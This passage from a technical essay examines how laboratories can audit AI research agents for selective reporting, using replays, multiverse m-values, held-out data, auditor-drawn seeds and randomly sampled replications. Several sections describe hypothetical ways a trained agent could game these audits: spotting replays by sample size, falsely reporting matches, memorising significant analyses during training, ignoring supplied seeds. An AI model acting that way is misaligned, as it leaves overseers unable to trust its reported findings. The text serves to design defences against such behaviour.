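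The team tested this on two tasks with known answers. One was to estimate how many scientific peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none because the reviews predate public chatbots. The other was to judge which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The diet had not changed between the two days, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. It counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

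Most hacks didn't carry over to the next model. The procedure would have blocked 73.9% of them on the reviews and 72.7% on the diaries. When the team assumed a dishonest researcher would choose the combination strategically, the procedure still blocked at least 60%, and when all the models came from a single company, it blocked at least half. The team also preregistered its own test in March 2026. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on the first eligible model, Grok 4.20.

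The diary result is weaker than it looks because the 53% threshold is much easier to reach than statistical significance, which Thomas and colleagues put at 59% for their sample of 100 pairs of days. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day at least 53% of the time in about 31% of tests. If it passed once by luck, it would fail the next test about 69% of the time, which is close to the 72.7% that the team found. The procedure is still useful if it removes lucky results, but the 72.7% figure doesn't show how often a deliberately biased prompt stops working on a new model.

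The procedure also changes the model but keeps the same texts, so if people in the sample happened to eat less on the second day, the same difference would appear with every accurate model. If about 27% of hacks carry over, an agent that registered four independent hacks would have a 72% chance that at least one carried over.

### What a complete log still misses

One agent's log doesn't record how many other agents had the same task. Suppose a laboratory gives 20 agents the same dataset, and each runs one test. Every log would contain a single test, but reporting only the best result would be much like having one agent run 20 tests. The laboratory would have to combine the logs of every agent that used the dataset to notice the selection. It would also have to record its own instructions, because a person who rewrites the prompt after each disappointing result is also searching for a better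 one.

Selection among projects on different questions works differently because, as Vu and Faridani showed, discarding results based on their test statistics doesn't change how likely a finding with a given p-value is to replicate. But an agent that can test thousands of ideas may include many that a human would have considered too unlikely to be worth testing. A smaller share of its significant results would then be true, even if it ran only one planned test of each idea, and a predictor trained on human research couldn't detect the change.

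A register of every project that an agent starts would help with this. If 6% of the agent's planned tests were significant at 0.05, that would be barely more than the 5% expected with no real effects. With 80% power, only about 18% of those significant results would reflect real effects. The laboratory couldn't learn the overall share of significant tests from the finished papers or from the log of any one project.

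Training can also hide a search for significant results. If a laboratory trains an agent repeatedly on the same datasets and rewards low p-values, the agent may learn which analysis of each dataset gives a significant result. It could then name that analysis in its plan before opening the data and run it once. The log would match the plan and show no search, because the search took place during training.

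## Auditing the search with replays and new data

A run log shows what an agent did with one dataset, but correcting for a search also requires knowing what the agent would have done with a different one. A laboratory can find this out by resetting the agent and running it again on different data. It can also test the agent's finding on data the agent has never seen, which works even if the agent hid its search or carried it out during training.

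### How a replay works

Gunsilius and colleagues use such reruns, which they call replays, to correct a reported p-value. The method starts after an agent has analysed a dataset and reported one finding, along with the code that produces it. The laboratory then does the following:

1. It draws many smaller random samples from the dataset and runs the agent's finished code on each. The agent itself isn't involved yet.
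2. It sorts the samples into a low group, where the code gives a p-value at or below the reported one, and a high group, where the p-value is above it.
3. It resets the agent and gives it one sample with the original prompt, so that the agent chooses an analysis from scratch. It repeats this for many samples from each group.
4. It asks each rerun to state the statistical model and hypothesis it chose. Only then does it show the rerun the original agent's description and ask whether the two match.
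5. It counts the matches in each group.

If the agent chose its analysis without regard to the result, it will choose the same analysis about equally often in both groups. If it chooses that analysis more often in the low group, that is evidence that it selected the analysis based on the result.

The samples have to look like ordinary datasets. Gunsilius and colleagues never draw the same observation twice for one sample, because an agent might notice the duplicates and change its analysis. They also edit the codebook to match each sample. In early tests they hadn't, and some agents noticed the wrong sample size and spent time trying to explain it. The samples are smaller than the original dataset because the original may have quirks that led the agent to its analysis, and a small sample keeps less of them.

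### Deriving the corrected p-value

Call the reported p-value *u*. Without selection, a dataset with no effect has a probability *u* of giving a p-value that low. With selection, only the datasets on which the agent reports this analysis count, and they may not be typical. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a p-value of *u* or less among them:

P(p ≤ *u*, given that the agent chose the analysis) = P(p ≤ *u*) × P(agent chooses it, given p ≤ *u*) / P(agent chooses it).

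If there is no effect, P(p ≤ *u*) is just *u*. The rest of the right-hand side is the selection multiplier, so

corrected p-value = reported p-value × selection multiplier.

Gunsilius and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two analyses, A and B. It reports A with a probability of one minus A's p-value, and otherwise reports B. It therefore reports A 95% of the time when A's p-value is 0.05, and 10% of the time when it is 0.9. If A measures no real effect, its p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the agent reports A half the time overall. When A's p-value is 0.05 or less, the agent reports it 97.5% of the time on average. A test that should be wrong 5% of the time is therefore wrong in 9.75% of the reports about A (0.05 × 0.975/0.5). To bring the rate back to 5%, the laboratory would have to require a reported p-value of about 0.025 or less.

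With a real agent, nobody knows the selection rule, so the laboratory has to estimate the multiplier from the match counts. Because the laboratory chose how many samples to take from each group, it must first weight the groups by how common they would be if there were no effect. For GPT-6-Luna's analysis of the minimum-wage data (p = 0.0252), the agent made the same choice in 143 of 1,135 replays in the low group and 133 of 1,850 in the high group. Out of 10,000 datasets with no effect, 252 would belong in the low group, and the agent would choose this analysis on about 32 of those and about 701 of the other 9,748. The corrected p-value is 32 out of 733, or 0.043.

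That is still below 0.05, but it is estimated from a limited number of replays. Gunsilius and colleagues call a result significant only if the upper 95% confidence limit of the corrected p-value is below 0.05. Here the limit is 0.052, so the finding narrowly fails. Luna's finding about immigration and support for the unemployed has a larger multiplier but passes because its original p-value was lower. The correction raises that p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

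The replay correction can raise a p-value much less than correcting for the number of tests does. GPT-6.1-Sol's own Holm correction had raised its minimum-wage p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay correction raises it to 0.053. An agent can run any number of checks without increasing the replay correction, as long as their results don't affect which analysis it reports.

### Error rates and power

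Gunsilius and colleagues first tried the method on a simple program whose selection rule they knew, so they could calculate the exact correction. The program tested six unrelated outcomes, then reported the one with the lowest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The estimated correction led to the same verdict as the exact one in 96.2% of 400 datasets with 25 replays in each group, and in 99.8% with 1,000 in each group.

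They then applied the method to Luna on the simulated job-programme trials and on the three published studies with shuffled or imaginary treatments. The table gives the share of datasets with a significant result.

| Data | Replays per dataset | Agent's own p-value | Replay test | Test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% expected |
| Published studies, no effect | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% expected |
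| Simulated trials, effect of 6.2 points | 240 | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trials, effect of 9.6 points | 240 | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The first two rows show a very large improvement, though each is based on only about 100 datasets. The replay test gave false positives on 3 of 34 datasets for two of the three published studies and on none for the third.

The lower rows show how much power the correction loses when an effect is real. For the smaller effect, the replay test found a significant result about half the time, compared with 78.8% for someone who knew beforehand which outcome to test. Some of the loss came from Luna choosing an outcome that the programme hadn't changed. When it chose an affected outcome, the replay test found a significant result 56.3% of the time. More replays would probably also help, because the test was stricter than it needed to be with 240. Its false-positive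 rate was only 2.0% on the simulated trials with no effect.

The correction also works poorly when an agent rarely repeats its choices. In the simulated trials with no effect, Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of the low-group replays and 0.31% of the high-group replays. With so few matches, the multiplier was imprecise. Its median was 19, with a typical confidence interval from 7 to 44. For 19 of the 99 datasets, neither group had any matches, so the multiplier couldn't be estimated and the test counted the finding as not significant. An honest agent whose choices varied at random would have the same problem.

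Even so, the method did better than the agents' own corrections. On the 49 simulated datasets where Sol had reported the same real effect, its own corrections left 30 findings significant. Correcting for the selection of that analysis left 39 significant, including all 30 of those.

### What a replay costs

Replays are slow because the agent has to choose an analysis again each time, which in some of the experiments took up to 157,000 times as long as running the finished code. To reduce the number of replays needed, Gunsilius and colleagues run a small pilot and use its results to decide how to divide the remaining replays between the two groups. This cut the number needed for a given precision by a factor of three to five, but they still used 1,000 replays for the immigration finding and 3,000 for the minimum wage finding.

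They report the number of runs but not their price. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 for each run of their agents, which took about 15 minutes. At that price, 240 replays would cost about $400 and take 60 hours of agent time, and 640 would cost about $1,075. These estimates are rough because the two teams used different models and tasks. A laboratory could easily afford either number of replays for one important finding. Using 240 replays to calculate the reward for each of 1,000 findings would cost about $400,000, so replays are better suited to auditing a random sample of an agent's work than to scoring all of it.

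### What the correction assumes

The correction depends on what Gunsilius and colleagues call the "Trust your agent" assumption. It requires that the code matches the agent's description, that each rerun describes its analysis accurately, and that the rerun correctly judges whether its analysis matches the original. For the minimum-wage data, where the analyses were harder to compare, they used the stronger Sol model to review Luna's judgments. A laboratory could add a mechanical check by running the original and rerun code on the same sample, because the same analysis should return the same estimate.

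The laboratory measures selection on small samples and applies the result to the full dataset, so the agent's selection must also be at least as strong on the small samples as on the full dataset. Even an honest agent can fail this condition, because an effect that is clear enough in 2,000 observations to influence its choice may be undetectable in 200. Running more replays won't correct the error. The mathematical guarantee also applies only as datasets grow and the samples become a vanishing share of them. The simulations used a tenth of each dataset, but the minimum-wage replays used 150 of 410 restaurants and the immigration replays used 16 of 46 countries.

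Other limits are easier to foresee. The observations, or the groups that the laboratory samples, must be independent, which excludes a single time series. The method treats two runs as matching if they use the same model and hypothesis, so it doesn't correct for an agent that tries several formulas for the standard error and keeps the one with the lowest p-value. It also doesn't correct for a person who rewrites the prompt after seeing results or picks the best of 20 agents' reports, because the replays repeat only the agent's part of the selection.

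### Agents trained to pass

Gunsilius and colleagues tested commercial models that were not rewarded for lowering the corrected p-value. An agent trained with such a reward could legitimately do well by settling on an analysis before looking at the results. Its multiplier would then be 1, leaving its p-value unchanged. But the agent might also learn to break the correction's assumptions.

An agent could recognise a replay by its sample size. Suppose it searches for the lowest p-value when a dataset has 2,000 rows, but picks one of 18 analyses at random when a dataset has 200, as in the replays. It would then choose the original analysis in about one replay in 18 in both groups. The estimated multiplier would be about 1, so the correction would leave a heavily selected p-value almost unchanged. If the agent instead avoided favourable results in small datasets, the multiplier would fall below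 1 and the corrected p-value would be lower than the reported one. A laboratory could prevent that by never letting the correction lower a p-value, and could make replays harder to recognise by giving the agent real assignments of many sizes.

Training could also lead agents to misjudge whether their reruns match the original. The original agent gets a lower corrected p-value if reruns in the high group are wrongly reported as matches. The agents doing the reruns don't know which group they are in, but they can see whether their results are weak. The mechanical comparison of programs would catch most of these false matches.

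For a randomised trial, a laboratory can avoid small samples by shuffling the record of who received the treatment, as Gunsilius and colleagues did with two of the published studies, and giving the agent the full dataset. An agent that doesn't select for significance should then report a significant result about 5% of the time, or an average of one in 20 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 would average about 11 in 20 at its rate in the simulated trials, which was the lowest of the four models. Twenty runs would cost about $34 at the price Miao and colleagues paid. This test measures an agent's general habits but doesn't correct any particular finding.

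None of these reruns would expose an agent that had learned during training which analysis of a familiar dataset gives a low p-value. It would choose that analysis on every sample, just as an agent with a fixed and honest plan would, and have a multiplier of 1. On shuffled data it would choose the same analysis and get a significant result only 5% of the time.

### Comparing a finding with its alternatives

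Miao and colleagues keep the data fixed and vary the analysis instead. Their method, the agentic bootstrap, collects many analyses that someone might reasonably have reported and checks where the reported result falls among them. A language model first describes researchers with opposing beliefs and one with no stated belief. Many agents then analyse the data in those roles, and the system records every analysis they try. A separate AI reviewer removes analyses with major errors. For the question of immigration and welfare, 60 runs produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 remained after this review.

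The m-value, short for multiverse value, is a result's position in that collection. It is twice the share of analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it).

If 1% of the analyses gave a z-value as low as the reported one, the m-value would be 0.02. A result drawn at random from the collection would have an m-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time.

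On the immigration question, the middle 95% of the analyses had z-values from −5.3 to 2.9. A researcher could therefore have reported a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one without an obvious error. Much of this spread depended on whether the analysis used the number of immigrants living in a country, which mostly gave negative results, or the number arriving, which tended to give positive ones. Measured as effect sizes, the range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

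Miao and colleagues used this collection to assess 897 analyses by 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% did, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant analyses. Miao and colleagues interpret the excess as a sign of selective reporting. That is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used model types the agents never tried, so some may have been extreme because the methods differed.

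The collection cost about $100, and a laboratory could use it to judge every claim about the same question. If a different model produced the collection, an agent trained on the reward couldn't influence it. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt theirs with Codex and GPT-5.4, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. But the m-value depends on which roles the laboratory includes. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding a researcher with extreme views could make an extreme result look ordinary without any change to the result or the data. Newer models also seem to ignore such roles, so their analyses may vary less.

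### Where the two methods disagree

Gunsilius and colleagues calculated both measures for Luna's immigration finding. They collected 811 analyses from 60 runs, using prompts from both sides of the debate and a neutral one. About 12% had a z-value at or below Luna's −2.63, which gives an m-value of 0.23, so the finding was unremarkable by that measure. The selection multiplier was 2.42, meaning Luna was much more likely to report the analysis when its result was strong. These results are compatible, because an agent can select a finding for its significance even when many other analyses of the same data give similar results.

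The multiplier and the m-value can also disagree in the opposite direction. An agent might measure welfare support in the same unusual way whatever the result. Its multiplier would be 1, so its p-value would need no correction, but the m-value could be very low because most other researchers would have found something different. The low m-value would then be a useful warning that the conclusion depends on that measure.

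The m-value is also a weak test for short searches. If the collection contains 20 analyses and the agent reports the most extreme, the m-value is 2 × 1/20, or 0.10. Yet a search of that length has a 64% chance of producing a significant result when there is no effect. Because every analysis uses the same data, a chance difference between the groups in the sample could shift all the results together, making the finding look typical even though it would fail to replicate.

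The corrected p-value is therefore closer to what a laboratory needs to predict replication. The m-value would be more useful as an additional input to the predictor than as a replacement for the p-value.

### Held-out data

A laboratory can avoid estimating how much the agent searched by testing the finding on data the agent couldn't have used to choose it. It might give the agent half of a dataset, wait for its code, then run the code once on the other half. If the code is sound, a nonexistent effect has a 5% chance of appearing significant in the held-out half, however many analyses the agent tried on its own half.

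The simulated trials support this. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's programs on new datasets with no effect, between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, compared with 98% on the datasets that Luna had searched.

Splitting a dataset reduces power. A test with 78.8% power on the full sample has about 50% on half of it, nearly the same as the replay test with 240 reruns. The split's actual power would be lower, because an agent with half the data would choose the wrong outcome more often. If the laboratory gave the agent only a fifth of the data and tested on the rest, the final test's power would rise to about 70%, but the agent would have less to learn from. Neither loss matters much with a very large dataset.

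Held-out data would catch an agent that memorised a lucky analysis, if the held-out observations played no part in its training. However, the same badly worded question or unusual year can affect all the observations in a survey, so a result that holds up in both the original and held-out data may still fail in a new study.

### How repeated use wears out a holdout

A held-out sample, or holdout, is fully reliable only once. If the agent sees the result and submits a revised analysis, that analysis depends partly on the holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this problem with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 variables each and put half of the cases in a holdout. They labelled every case at random, so no method could predict the labels of new cases with more than 50% accuracy.

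The simulated analyst looked for variables that were slightly correlated with the labels in the training half, then kept only those whose correlation in the holdout had the same sign and was also large enough. It then combined the 500 kept variables with the strongest correlations in the training half. Each was related to the holdout's labels only by chance, but together they predicted those labels with over 63% accuracy. In a sample of 10,000, that is about 26 standard errors above 50%, so an ordinary test would give a p-value of practically zero. On new data, the accuracy would be 50%.

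Training an agent could have a similar effect. If the reward depends on a holdout, every rewarded attempt uses the holdout again. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever scored well, even if it never sees the scores. After thousands of attempts on one dataset, it could learn which analyses succeed in the held-out half as well as the visible one.

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout to slow this down. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy. If the training and holdout values are close, the algorithm returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added. It stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these noisy values. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout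 prevented the false 63% result, though its answers could be off by as much as four percentage points.

Thresholdout can answer an enormous number of questions if few of them involve overfitting, but an agent that keeps submitting lucky results from its training data would quickly use up the budget. The proven guarantee also requires a very large holdout. Keeping 1,000 answers within five percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, while allowing ten cases of overfitting, takes about 70 million observations. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

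Another of their algorithms, SparseValidate, suggests a simpler rule for hypothesis tests. The laboratory returns only "pass" or "fail" and retires the holdout after the first pass. Until then, the agent knows only that its earlier submissions failed, so its next submission can't depend on anything else about the holdout. The chance of a false pass is then at most the number of submissions times the significance threshold. For ten submissions at a threshold of 0.005, that is at most 5%. This is a Bonferroni correction, but the laboratory only has to count submissions to its own system, not the analyses the agent tried beforehand.

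### Seeds drawn by an auditor

In a machine-learning experiment, an auditor (a person or program outside the agent's control) can draw ten random seeds after the agent submits its final code, then run the code on them. The agent can't have chosen its method because it did well on those seeds. The auditor should also run the baseline on new seeds and check that the scores change from seed to seed, because an agent could write code that ignores the seed it receives.

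Selection can return if the agent is allowed to resubmit. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the earlier example, and the auditor averages ten new seeds for each submission. If the agent submits 100 equally good versions and the laboratory keeps the one with the best score, that score will be about 0.4 points too high on average. Rerunning the chosen version on another ten seeds, drawn after the choice, would give an unbiased score.

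This matters less if the laboratory rewards every submission separately, because the luck in each score then averages out over many submissions and the agent gains nothing by resubmitting the same method.

### Replicating a random sample of claims

For studies of people, the closest equivalent is a replication with new participants. A laboratory can't afford to replicate every claim, but it can replicate a random sample and penalize failures. It has to draw the sample after the agent submits its claims, and expensive studies need a real chance of being selected. Otherwise the agent could learn to save its doubtful claims for topics that the laboratory never replicates.

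Suppose a claim earns 1 point unless a replication fails, in which case the agent loses 9 points. If *c* is the chance that the laboratory catches a false claim, the expected reward for making one is

(1 − *c*) × 1 − *c* × 9 = 1 − 10*c*.

This is zero when *c* is 10%, so false claims have a negative expected reward once the laboratory catches more than 10% of them. To catch that many, it has to replicate slightly more than 10% of claims, because a false claim has a 2.5% chance of replicating significantly in the right direction. At SCORE's rate, with roughly 4% of claims due for a test on new data, the penalty would have to be about 25 times the reward.

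The penalty also falls on honest claims, because replications of real effects sometimes fail. The table shows the expected reward with a 9-point penalty.

| Claim | Chance that a replication fails | Reward if 12% of claims are replicated | Reward if 20% are replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 97.5% | −0.17 | −0.95 |
| Real effect, replication with 90% power | 10% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Real effect, replication with 78.8% power | 21.2% | 0.75 | 0.58 |
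| Real effect, replication with 50% power | 50% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Typical medical trial at p = 0.05, same-size replication | 71% | 0.15 | −0.42 |

The 78.8% row uses the power that the test chosen in advance had in the simulated trials. At the lower audit rate, an agent that honestly reports such an effect loses a quarter of its reward to replications that fail by chance. The laboratory can reduce this loss by running larger replications, but then each audit costs more.

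These rewards also determine how likely a claim must be to replicate before the agent should report it. If the agent earns nothing by staying silent, a claim is worth reporting at the 12% audit rate when its chance of replicating is above about 17%. At the 20% rate, that chance must be above 50%. A laboratory that wants only dependable findings therefore needs more audits or a larger penalty than the minimum that makes false claims unprofitable. If it raises either too much, the agent will do best by reporting only obvious effects.

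Replicating 1.2% of claims with a 99-point penalty gives the same expected rewards as replicating 12% with a 9-point penalty, and it costs less. But the agent would then go long stretches without a penalty and occasionally receive a large one, sometimes for an honest claim. Such a noisy reward is hard to learn from, especially when each replication takes months.

Replicating even a few randomly chosen findings would show whether the predictor still works. In the earlier example, a predictor trained on honest research predicted that 79% of an agent's findings would replicate, when only 44% would. Suppose the laboratory replicates 20 of the agent's findings and treats fewer than 12 successes as a sign that the predictor is wrong. The laboratory would detect the problem 89% of the time, and if the predictor were right, there would be a false alarm only about 1% of the time. This test doesn't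 require the agent's log, the agent's cooperation or a theory of how the agent searched.
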